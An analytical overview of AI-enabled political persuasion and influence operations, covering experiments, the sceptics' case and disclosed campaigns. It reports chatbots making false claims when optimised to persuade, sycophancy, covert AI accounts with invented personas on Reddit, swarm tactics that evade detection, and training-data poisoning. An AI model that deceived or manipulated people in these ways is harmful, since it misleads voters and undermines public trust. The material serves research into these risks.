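# AI-driven manipulation and persuasion of public opinion as a malicious-use risk

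## What the risk is, and the argument over whether AI makes it worse

AI-driven manipulation of public opinion is the use of general-purpose AI to shift what large numbers of people believe, through persuasion or false content, usually for political ends. General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, and includes the large language models behind chatbots. The main worries are about elections and whether people who see many convincing fakes will stop trusting true information too. States, political parties and firms for hire ran campaigns to manipulate public opinion long before these models existed, so the dispute is mostly about what AI adds.

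An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to shift a public's opinions, often through fake accounts or outlets. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites a small case in which the operators of a state-backed campaign began using AI and, over the same period, published more articles. A survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. These findings are worrying, but they don't show how many people came across the articles or whether any of those people changed their opinions. Most of the disagreement about this risk is about those two unknowns.

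Manipulation means influencing people without their full awareness or understanding. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) contrast it with rational persuasion, which relies on honest argument and leaves people able to endorse the new belief as their own. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about where to draw the line. For example, a campaign that posts only true statements through a thousand invented citizens is hard to classify, because the posts are accurate but mislead readers about who is speaking. Deepfakes are a clearer case. They are AI-made or AI-altered images, recordings or videos that show a person saying or doing something that did not happen.

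### The International AI Safety Report's account

The *International AI Safety Report* is a scientific review that governments set up after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate its advisory panel. Every edition has listed this risk under malicious use, beside cyberattacks, but the heading has changed each time. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), used "Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion". The January 2025 edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), used "Manipulation of public opinion", and the second edition, in February 2026, used "Influence and manipulation".

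The latest change came with a change of subject. The 2025 edition is mostly about malicious people making and broadcasting fake text, images and video. The 2026 edition adds what happens in conversations with chatbots, including their tendency to tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy). It also covers influence that nobody intended, as when developers tune a companion app to keep people engaged and some users come to depend on it. These concerns are real, but much of the newer material is about harm to individuals, and a user's dependence on a companion app isn't evidence that anyone can swing an election.

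In 2025, Bengio judged that AI makes persuasive content easier to produce at scale, but that there was limited evidence of how common or effective AI-driven manipulation is and no scientific consensus on its likely impact. A year later the laboratory evidence was stronger, and Bengio and colleagues reported that, in experiments, AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing. They called real-world use "documented but not yet widespread" and warned that it may grow as the models improve. Evidence about effects outside the laboratory was still thin.

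Developers and regulators classify the risk differently. OpenAI rated political persuasion a "medium risk" for its o1 model in 2024, relying mainly on raters' impressions of how persuasive a message was. Chen, Kalla and colleagues objected in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) that such impressions rarely match a message's actual effect. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework and left it to be handled through its usage rules. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four "systemic" risks that its signatories commit to assessing. EU law uses "systemic" for large-scale harm of any origin, whereas Bengio and colleagues use it only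 for the effects of widespread deployment.

### From intent to impact

In 2025, Bengio described the risk as a series of stages between intent and social impact, with strong evidence for the early stages and sparse evidence for the later ones. For example, someone who wants to swing an election with false stories has to produce them and get them onto platforms and into people's feeds. People then have to notice the stories among everything else in their feeds and believe them. Finally, the belief has to change something, such as a vote or a decision to stay at home.

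There is little dispute that AI can produce convincing content cheaply. People often cannot tell AI text from human text, and they overrate their ability to do so. In one study, nearly 99% of participants failed at least once to spot AI-written fake news, although a single mistake was enough to be counted. Bengio cites an estimate that highly reliable models could cut the cost of generating content by up to 70%.

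Evidence on distribution is weaker than it looks. Participants in that same study shared AI-written and human-written fake news at about the same rate, roughly 12%, and Bengio infers that fabricated content of either kind "can easily go viral". The experiment doesn't fully support that inference, because the researchers put the stories in front of participants, while a real campaign has to pay or work to reach people. Participants also rated the AI-written stories about 20% less accurate but shared them just as often, so a story can apparently spread to some extent through people who don't much believe it.

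Researchers have studied belief mostly in experiments. They usually measure the persuasive effect, which is the difference in average opinion between people exposed to a message and a control group at the end of the experiment, in points on a stated scale. Some studies test a static message, a fixed text that people read, and others test a conversation with a chatbot. Both can change opinions, at least among people who have agreed to pay attention.

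There is very little evidence about effects on behaviour. Of 99 studies of fake news in one systematic review, only eight tried to measure direct impacts. Those eight generally found that fake news spread narrowly and that particular groups of users consumed most of it.

Bengio attributes the sparse evidence at the later stages to "research gaps" and doesn't treat it as proof that campaigns fail. This reading is right, but it doesn't support either side of the argument. We can't assume unmeasured effects are large, and the results of the few existing studies lean towards small effects.

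Some harm might also bypass the chain. If people learn that any recording could be fake, they may come to doubt all recordings, even if no particular fake has changed their minds. A politician caught on tape can then dismiss the tape as AI-generated, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. But Bengio suggests that societies may adjust their standards of proof, as they did when photo-editing software arrived.

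### The case for concern

Older campaigns had to choose between quality and quantity. Automated accounts were cheap, but they were repetitive and could not sustain a conversation. Human operators could write plausible posts, but they were slow and expensive, and a few of them could not pass for many different people for long. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe both limits in *IO Factory* and argue that language models remove both at once. A single operator can now produce large amounts of fluent text, in a range of voices and in the idiom of each target community.

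AI's ability to hold a conversation may matter more than the volume of text it can produce. Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can ask a voter what bothers them about a policy and answer that objection. In trials by Chen and colleagues, the computing for one such exchange cost about five cents. Face-to-face canvassers can do the same, but they need wages and can only visit one doorstep at a time. Bengio and colleagues expect chatbots' influence to grow if users become attached to them and rely on them for advice. They also note that developers who train models on users' approval may unintentionally reward manipulation. Studies conflict on whether tailoring a message to its reader makes it much more persuasive.

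The problem is also economic. Şimşek (2026), in *Safeguarding Access to Reliable Information in the Age of AI*, points out that false content has become cheap to produce, while verification still takes skilled people and time. Platforms earn money from engagement whether or not the content is true. On this view, AI does damage even when no single fake succeeds, because the people who verify content fall further behind.

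### The sceptics' reply

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, accept that AI makes false content easier to produce but deny that this matters much. False content has no effect until somebody sees it, and people have limited attention. The internet already holds far more misinformation than anyone reads, nearly all of it free, and producing more doesn't give people more time to read it.

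They also think that demand for misinformation is limited. The average internet user consumes very little of it, while a small, very active minority consumes most of it. People in this minority are distinguished by low trust in institutions or strong partisanship, not by special access to misinformation. They look for stories that support what they already think, and they find plenty without AI. Conspiracy theories are about equally available online across the world, yet they are more popular in more corrupt countries, which is hard to explain if supply is the main factor.

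Better fakes run into the same difficulty. Photoshop has been around for decades, yet journalists and fact-checkers still have more trouble with pictures taken out of context and "cheapfakes", crude manipulations that need no AI, than with deepfakes. If a cropped photograph is enough to mislead people, a more realistic fake adds little. AI can also help reliable news outlets. Since most people get nearly all their news from mainstream sources, Simon, Altay and Mercier estimate that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it raised that of reliable content to tip the balance towards misinformation. Their estimate covers misleading content, but not campaigns that persuade with slanted but accurate material.

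These arguments rest on the idea of a distribution bottleneck, the claim that manipulation campaigns are limited by getting content seen, not by making it. Past influence operations give this claim some support. In the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, one percent of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

To estimate what it costs to recruit and persuade voters with a chatbot, Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk politics with one. One version offered a dollar. Of the 8,253 people who saw that version, 73 went on to make at least two statements to the chatbot, which suggests the approach would be hard to scale. Including recruitment, they estimated that the chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, depending on how people are found, against $100 for ordinary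 video advertising. This comparison favors the chatbot because it assumes that a real-world ad keeps only 1% of the effect it has in a survey experiment, the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted, while the chatbot keeps all of its effect. Using the experts' median guess of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

Real audiences are harder to persuade for other reasons. Bengio and colleagues observe that people outside the laboratory hear competing messages, which weakens the influence of any one source, and that being wrong has worse consequences for them than it does in a survey.

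The sceptics make a good case that cheaper production alone changes little. They also argue that the liar's dividend depends more on partisanship and trust than on technology. Donald Trump, for example, was questioning the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape in 2017. But if cheap fakes already suffice, it follows that AI adds little, not that manipulation is harmless. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media. They also set aside, as "entirely speculative", the idea of using chatbots to form relationships with people at scale and then feed them misinformation. By 2026 companion apps had tens of millions of users, so such relationships are no longer hypothetical, though nobody has shown that a campaign has exploited them. Whoever controls a chatbot that people already use doesn't need to buy their attention.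 Simon and Altay still hold their general view, and argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that observers overestimated AI's influence on the 2024 elections.

### Could AI make distribution cheap as well?

The bottleneck argument depends on the assumption that AI helps with little besides writing. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. They think the 2016 Russian operation showed the limits of human labour, and they expect AI agents, programs that plan and act with little supervision, to overcome those limits. They define a malicious swarm as a set of such agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal in different voices, adapt to reactions as they come in, need little human oversight and can operate across platforms.

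An operator could use a swarm of AI agents to map a social network, pick out receptive communities and place a convincing fake member in each. The agents would like and repeat one another's posts so that ranking algorithms treat the posts as popular. Because each account would write differently and post at different times, detectors that look for similar behaviour would miss them. The operator could also test thousands of wordings and keep the ones that spread. The result would be what Schroeder and colleagues call synthetic consensus, the false impression that many unconnected people agree. They think this would work because people are influenced more by their peers than by evidence.

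They describe another way around the bottleneck. A campaign can fill the web with articles that hardly any human reads, in the hope that AI developers' crawlers collect them and chatbots later repeat the claims. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of domains with little human traffic, looks built for this.

The swarm argument answers part of the objection by giving good reasons to think that running accounts, joining communities and gaming rankings will get cheaper. It also avoids the point about limited demand, since a person who reads a gardening forum and finds several regulars complaining about the electoral commission never went looking for misinformation. But swarms don't create attention. A feed has room for only so many posts, rival campaigns can run swarms of their own, and platforms still decide what to show. Platforms have mixed motives,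 because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, but a mass departure of real users would ruin those figures. Schroeder and colleagues themselves say the harms depend on how platforms and governments respond.

Simulations can't settle the argument yet. Olejnik and colleagues, including Schroeder, built a model social platform with up to 100,000 agents and compared runs with and without covert operators. They built in the sceptics' premise that a post has no effect until a simulated civilian encounters it. How far opinions then move depends on update rules the researchers chose in advance, and they say clearly that the result does not estimate real-world persuasion.

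As of October 2026, Schroeder and colleagues had found "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations first, in which people supply judgement, local knowledge and credibility while AI supplies volume and translation. Mixed operations may overcome the distribution bottleneck better than swarms would, because an influencer with a following already has an audience.

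Their work on Africa also gives reason to doubt that a campaign needs a large audience. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, against 74% worldwide, which limits how many people a swarm could reach directly. But those online include many of the journalists, officials, teachers and religious leaders whose views spread through radio programmes and word of mouth. A campaign that persuaded a few hundred of them that the country had turned against its election commission would barely register in a count of people who saw the posts.

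## Controlled experiments on how far AI changes political opinions

The best evidence that AI can change political opinions comes from survey experiments. Researchers recruit adults online, ask their opinion on an issue, and randomly assign each person either to talk with a chatbot instructed to argue one side or to join a control group that does something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same question again. Because the groups were assigned at random, a clear gap between their average answers at the end is very likely due to the chatbot. Researchers use the initial answers to correct for chance differences between the groups, which makes the estimate of the chatbot's effect more precise.

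An effect in points on a 100-point scale is the average change in people's ratings, not the percentage of people who changed sides. A 4-point effect could mean that everyone moved by 4 points, or that one person in ten moved by 40 and nobody else moved. Someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 24 still opposes that candidate. To learn how many people would vote differently, researchers have to ask about voting separately.

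Early studies mostly tested static messages. For example, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025) reported that AI-written text can shift views on policy. Interest in conversation grew after Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that dialogues with a chatbot durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, though it wasn't clear that conversation itself caused the effect. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

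### How far opinions move

Much larger experiments did find an advantage for conversation. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had UK adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The three experiments collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom joined more than one experiment. The preprint from that July had reported the number of responses as the number of participants. A typical conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

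A 200-word static message moved opinions by about 6 points when GPT-4o wrote it and about 7 when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models moved them 2.9 and 3.6 points more, respectively. Some of that gain may come from spending more time on the subject, since the conversations took nine minutes, much longer than it takes to read 200 words.

Preferences between presidential candidates might be harder to shift than views on policy. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested this before the 2024 US election by randomly assigning 2,306 Americans to exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The two groups ended up 2.9 points apart on a 100-point scale of candidate preference. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the gaps were 10.0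 points in Canada (about 1,500 people) and 9.9 points in Poland (about 2,100 people).

These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Hackenburg and colleagues, who compared people who had a persuasive conversation with people who didn't. Lin and colleagues measured the difference between two groups whose chatbots argued for opposing sides. If the two chatbots in the Canadian experiment were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 5 points.

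Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. Compared with the pro-Trump chatbot, the pro-Harris one raised the share of people choosing Harris by 3.1 percentage points. In Canada, the chatbots for Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre raised their candidates' shares by 8.4 and 9.8 percentage points on the same kind of comparison. People answered minutes after the conversation, so these figures measure stated intentions rather than actual votes. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from ordinary campaign advertising.

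The largest effects came from a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise some psychedelic drugs, which the team tested on about 500 people. Among those without an extreme view, people who talked to a chatbot arguing for "yes" ended up 22.7 points more supportive than people who talked to one arguing for "no". Strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards "yes" relative to a control group, while strong supporters moved only 5.6 points towards "no". The groups were small, with only 99 strong opponents, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. People are probably easier to persuade on a question they have rarely thought about. That would make obscure referendums better targets for manipulation than presidential races, although the Canadian and Polish results show that effects can also be large in national contests.

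Campaigns already have ways to persuade people, so it matters whether chatbots are more effective. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In the first, some participants watched a campaign advertisement in favour of letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state tuition at state colleges. Others discussed the policy with a chatbot that argued for it, and a placebo group watched an unrelated video.

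The researchers reduced each answer to yes or no, counting indifference as no. On that measure, support was 13.5 percentage points higher than in the placebo group after the advertisement and 20.3 points higher after a chat with a chatbot. These are differences in shares of people, so they look larger than effects on a 100-point scale. Stretching the original question's five possible answers over 100 points gives effects of roughly 10 and 14 points, which makes the chatbots' lead look more modest.

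The chatbots had much more time to persuade people than the advertisement did. The median conversation ran to seven turns, with 614 words from the chatbot, while the advertisement lasted 43 seconds. The comparison is fair as a test of two tools a campaign might use, if people would sit through the chat, but it doesn't show that conversation is more persuasive per minute.

Chen, Kalla and Le also compared AI directly with an advertisement only once. A technical fault left a blank page in place of the minimum-wage advertisement, so they borrowed an estimate from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the samples. Their second experiment, which introduced GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had no advertisement. Their earlier work with an older model found no significant advantage over human campaigning, and partly for that reason they conclude that recent gains in general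 capability have made models substantially more persuasive. They may well be right, but they didn't test the older model alongside the new ones.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for the fear that models will automatically become more persuasive as they get bigger. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.59 points in persuasion. The gain was similar among open models that the researchers had tuned identically.

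But size mattered less than post-training, the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the 3.2 points the fitted trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing. Among the commercial models, all of which their developers had post-trained, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness.

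They also tried to train for persuasion directly. Their most successful method left the chatbot itself unchanged and added a reward model, a second AI model that scores possible replies. They built it by training a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would move the other person's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted 12 replies (20 in the last experiment), and the user saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

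The reward model added 2.3 points for the open Llama models, from a baseline of 7.3. The smallest of them rose from about 6 points to 9, which put it level with a much larger commercial model. Fine-tuning the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no significant difference. The reward model helped commercial models much less, by about 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their draft replies were so similar that choosing among them made little difference.

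It's worrying that a model small enough to run on a laptop can be made this persuasive, because its operator can avoid a developer's safeguards. The method is somewhat more expensive than the model's size suggests, since it needed tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants and a fine-tuned copy of GPT-4o. But the safeguards on commercial models did little to stop this kind of use anyway. Chen, Kalla and Le recorded no refusals to argue the assigned side in their first experiment and one in their second.

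Personalisation mattered less than many people feared after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, when a consultancy was said to have swung votes with finely targeted messages. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some chatbots the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some conditions details such as age, education and party. This added an average of 0.43 points to the 8.5-point shift in opinion that chatbots produced without it, and no method added more than 1 point. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot was 1.6 points less persuasive without personalisation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

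I'm a little cautious about this result because even an unpersonalised chatbot responds to what people write, and the experiments measure what a profile adds to that. The participants also didn't provide years of private messages, which a companion app might hold.

Facts seem to matter much more. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the chatbot one of eight instructions for each conversation. When told to use facts and evidence, it moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when told simply to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, moved opinions less than the simple instruction did. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

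Lin and colleagues told some chatbots not to use facts. With that instruction, the gap in opinion between people who talked to opposing chatbots fell from 10.0 points to about 4 in Canada, and from 9.9 to about 2 in Poland.

Chen, Kalla and Le reused the information prompt from Hackenburg and colleagues word for word but, unlike them, found no overall advantage over a plain instruction to persuade. The prompt made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made OpenAI's models much less so. GPT-5's effect on the yes-or-no measure, for example, dropped from 0.204 to 0.110.

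They offer two explanations: the studies tested different models, and forbidding a chatbot to use facts may make it a worse conversationalist, which would exaggerate the importance of facts in the Canadian and Polish experiments. The second explanation can't account for the conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues, who added an instruction without restricting the chatbot. Differences between models therefore probably explain most of that conflict.

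The choice of measure may also explain some of the conflict. In the first experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, the information prompt did slightly better on both issues when measured on the full five-point scale, though the differences were small enough to be chance. They also covered only two familiar American issues, and many participants had probably already heard the main facts. I think facts usually help, but a prompt that works on one model may not work on the next.

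### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. However, accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the more persuasive version of GPT-4o received the information prompt, the accurate share of its claims dropped from 78% to 62%.

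The researchers also estimated what someone could achieve by combining the best model, prompt and training. They used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive. Opinions in those conversations moved by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had started out opposed. About 30% of the chatbots' claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

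The evidence suggests that the false claims weren't what made the chatbots persuasive. When the team told a Llama model to make information up, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, conditions with more false claims weren't more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The false claims may appear because a chatbot under pressure to produce 25 facts in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones. This is only mildly reassuring, because the user still comes away with the false claims. As Rand told AIhub, an argument made entirely of accurate claims can also mislead by what it omits.

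In all three countries, Lin and colleagues found that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made less accurate claims, even though every chatbot was instructed to stick to the facts. When the team had 12 other models write opening replies, the pro-Trump replies were also less accurate than the pro-Harris ones. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what the models "know".

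An AI model did the rating here as well, so its political bias could affect the results. The researchers asked 801 Democrats and Republicans to review 80 of its verdicts, and on average the panel agreed with every one. The ratings also mix up falsehood with one-sidedness. For example, the rater gave zero out of 100 to a passage praising Harris's transparency, largely because the passage was subjective. The gap between left and right is probably real, but it isn't a simple count of false statements.

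### How long the effects last

A shift in opinion can affect an election only if it lasts until people vote. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, which is a lot for a nine-minute conversation.

The American evidence on candidates is weaker. Lin and colleagues estimated that about a third of each person's immediate change in preference remained more than a month later, or a quarter if everyone who didn't return had gone back to their old view. But when they compared the two groups directly, the difference in candidate preference was no longer statistically significant. Because the initial effect was small and some people had dropped out, the follow-up had little chance of detecting any remaining effect. The results are compatible with a lasting effect of under a point or with none.

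### What the experiments cannot show

The published tests lag behind the models people use. The newest models in any of these experiments date from late 2025, and some later papers used older ones. For example, *The AI's Poker Face*, which came out in October 2026, tested a November 2024 version of GPT-4o in spoken conversations about feminism with 616 people in the UK. No published persuasion experiment seems to have tested a model released in 2026. These newer models might be considerably more persuasive, but the results on post-training make it hard to predict this from their general abilities.

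A bigger limitation is that researchers paid people to take part. Participants in the UK experiments could leave after two turns and keep their fee. Most stayed much longer, so they can't have found the conversations too tedious, but they had already set time aside for a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people will sustain long, demanding political discussions with a chatbot in ordinary life, and call this perhaps the most important constraint on AI persuasion.

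Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that participants in the election experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them. It isn't clear which way this biases the results. Participants may have been more guarded than they would be with a fake account that hid its purpose. Or they may have reported a change of mind to be cooperative, since they knew the purpose of the conversation, although this makes it hard to explain the effects that lasted a month.

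Finally, each voter in the election experiments heard from only one side's chatbot, and nobody argued back. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, give some idea of what opposition could do. They had 2,144 people discuss economic misconceptions with ChatGPT, and a warning that the chatbot was politically biased cut its persuasive effect by 28%. A real opponent could repeat that warning for months and run a chatbot of its own.

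## Influence operations in use, and how many people they reach

Much of the non-experimental evidence on AI-assisted influence operations comes from AI developers, who can see what their customers ask for. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

### What OpenAI found among its own users

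OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two influence operations, one from Iran and one from Russia. The Iranian operation centered on seven invented Western journalists. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles about the US-Iran war and to draft pitches to editors. Roughly a dozen online outlets, mostly small or medium-sized, ran nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. Some of the content may have been accurate, even though the authors were fake.

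It's unclear how many people read the fake authors' articles. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but most followers of a page never open a given article. Some outlets were easier to get published in than others. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) cites a count of at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors in the UK-based Middle East Monitor. Another persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American site, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts before publication. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies.

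AI probably helped most with the language. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago, an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write prose that legitimate outlets would publish. The tactic is older. OpenAI compared the personas to "Alice Donovan", a fictitious journalist from a 2017 Russian campaign, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI* (2026).

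OpenAI rates how far an operation's content spreads on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. In an earlier Iranian case, OpenAI explained that Category 2 means activity on several platforms with no evidence that real people picked up or widely shared the content. The main X account in that case had 157 followers. The 2026 articles reached Category 4 because media outlets published them, while the comments stayed at Category 2.

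The Russian operation was the first that OpenAI has placed in Category 5, although the operators seem to have used ChatGPT for little of the work. They ran a fake think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, whose local staff apparently did research in good faith without knowing who employed them. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, but also to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the resulting claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

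The high rating came from a hoax in Peru. The operators said they had posed as a regional education authority and emailed schools in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event had taken place. A Polish outlet covered it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested an entry ban on people who declared support for Bandera. The story reached Poland, but one politician's response was enough to raise the rating, and the operators could easily have written the email without AI. They also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's warning against taking their claims of impact "at face value".

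A third operation had a more modest result. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel that published a "sovereignty index" flattering to Russia. The operators used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the institute's website on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. They also used it to write replies to real Substack users, usually asking them to follow the institute.

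OpenAI checked 36 of the website's articles and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, including an article on migration that the site credited to a professor of food science. The website's articles didn't come from ChatGPT. The operation's social media posts typically got few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the whole operation at the low end of Category 3.

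Operators don't always need false content. In one case from OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), accounts on X that were probably fake complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills, and linked to legitimate news stories about power prices. Many real people make the same complaint, so the accounts misled readers mostly about who was making it.

### The limits of developers' reports

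These cases suggest that AI has made influence operations easier to run without giving most of them a large audience. But the cases are a skewed sample, because each developer sees only its own users. OpenAI acknowledges that operators may use different models at different stages. It says the Russians in Latin America rarely used its models to create campaign content, but they could have used other models for that. An operator who runs an open model on private hardware won't appear in any developer's records.

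The sample probably also over-represents careless operators. Linvill thinks the Russians' habit of using ChatGPT as a shortcut helped get them caught. A more disciplined group would be harder to find and might be better at persuading people.

Developers also decide which cases to publish. They have a reason to publicise operations they stopped, and some reason to present their own product as a minor part of those operations. OpenAI's finding that stories placed in established media travelled further than posts from fake accounts is still useful, because it is consistent with distribution being the bottleneck. However, the Breakout Scale doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, and an article could reach a million people who already agree with it.

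### Two field studies

Independent researchers have occasionally studied real campaigns more closely. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) covers the small case mentioned earlier, in which a state-backed campaign published more after adopting AI. The researchers collected 22,889 articles that DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia, published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied stories almost word for word, mostly from the Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the switch because some articles still contained notes from the model, such as one explaining that the tone was critical of US support for Ukraine.

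The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Production had dropped in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues avoided exaggerating the change by using the busier period before the drop as their baseline. The articles also covered a wider range of topics, probably because the model could give any mainstream story the desired slant. The site no longer had to rely on outlets that already shared its politics.

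To test persuasion, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the main claim. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Professional partisan writers wrote the older articles, so the small difference reflects well on AI's ability to persuade.

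The study has two main weaknesses. It follows one site before and after a change, and the operators may have changed other things at the same time, such as hiring more staff. It also doesn't measure how many people read the site.

Influence operations were already producing a lot of content before AI. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* cites a figure of almost 1,000 items a week for Russia's Internet Research Agency at its height around the 2016 US election, with a team of 400. DC Weekly averaged about 650 articles a week over the study period, and for most of that time it copied them.

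Its real successes were a dozen or so carefully invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated the false story that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. The rewritten news mainly made the site look genuine. The Burke Institute used copied scholarship for much the same purpose, without AI.

The second field study tried to measure persuasion directly. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI-run accounts argue with people on Reddit's r/changemyview. Users of this forum post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their view. Neither the users nor the moderators knew about the experiment, and some accounts claimed invented personal histories, such as being a trauma counsellor. According to a draft of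 the results, the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate.

After the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, users objected that nobody had asked for their consent, and the researchers decided not to publish. Without a full paper, outsiders can't properly check how the team chose its discussions or calculated the human rate. The result would also be hard to generalise, because people on this forum have asked to hear opposing views. Still, a covert test avoids a problem with the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, whose participants knew that an AI would try to persuade them. The dispute over consent makes universities unlikely to approve another covert test.

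### How many opinions a chatbot campaign might change

Chen and colleagues come closest to combining persuasion with reach. They estimated that a chatbot costs less per persuaded voter than video advertising, but concluded that advertising is much easier to scale. Prolific, a platform for paid survey participants, was the cheapest way to find people, but it had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for an estimated 5,500 votes. Showing their one-dollar offer on Meta to 130 million American adults would bring in about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. A month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes.

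These figures don't show much of an advantage for advertising, since the Meta offer and the YouTube campaign each win roughly one vote for every 2,000 people who see them. But the figures are based on the lowest expert guess of how well advertisements work outside an experiment. With the median guess, the YouTube campaign would win about 294,000 votes.

The chatbot estimate may also be too generous. It assumes people recruited through Meta respond as strongly as paid survey participants, although the transcripts suggested the survey participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage. The offer also came from a university, and people would probably be less willing to accept one from a political campaign.

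A simple calculation shows how much depends on participation. The numbers are illustrative, and the result isn't a forecast:

1,000,000 people offered a chat × 1% who take part × 0.136 who change position × 0.4 persistence = 544 people

The 1% figure is roughly the share of people who had a conversation when Chen and colleagues offered a dollar. The 0.136 figure is close to the 13-point rise in support that they measured immediately after a chat about immigration. It counts people who moved towards the chatbot's side minus any who moved away.

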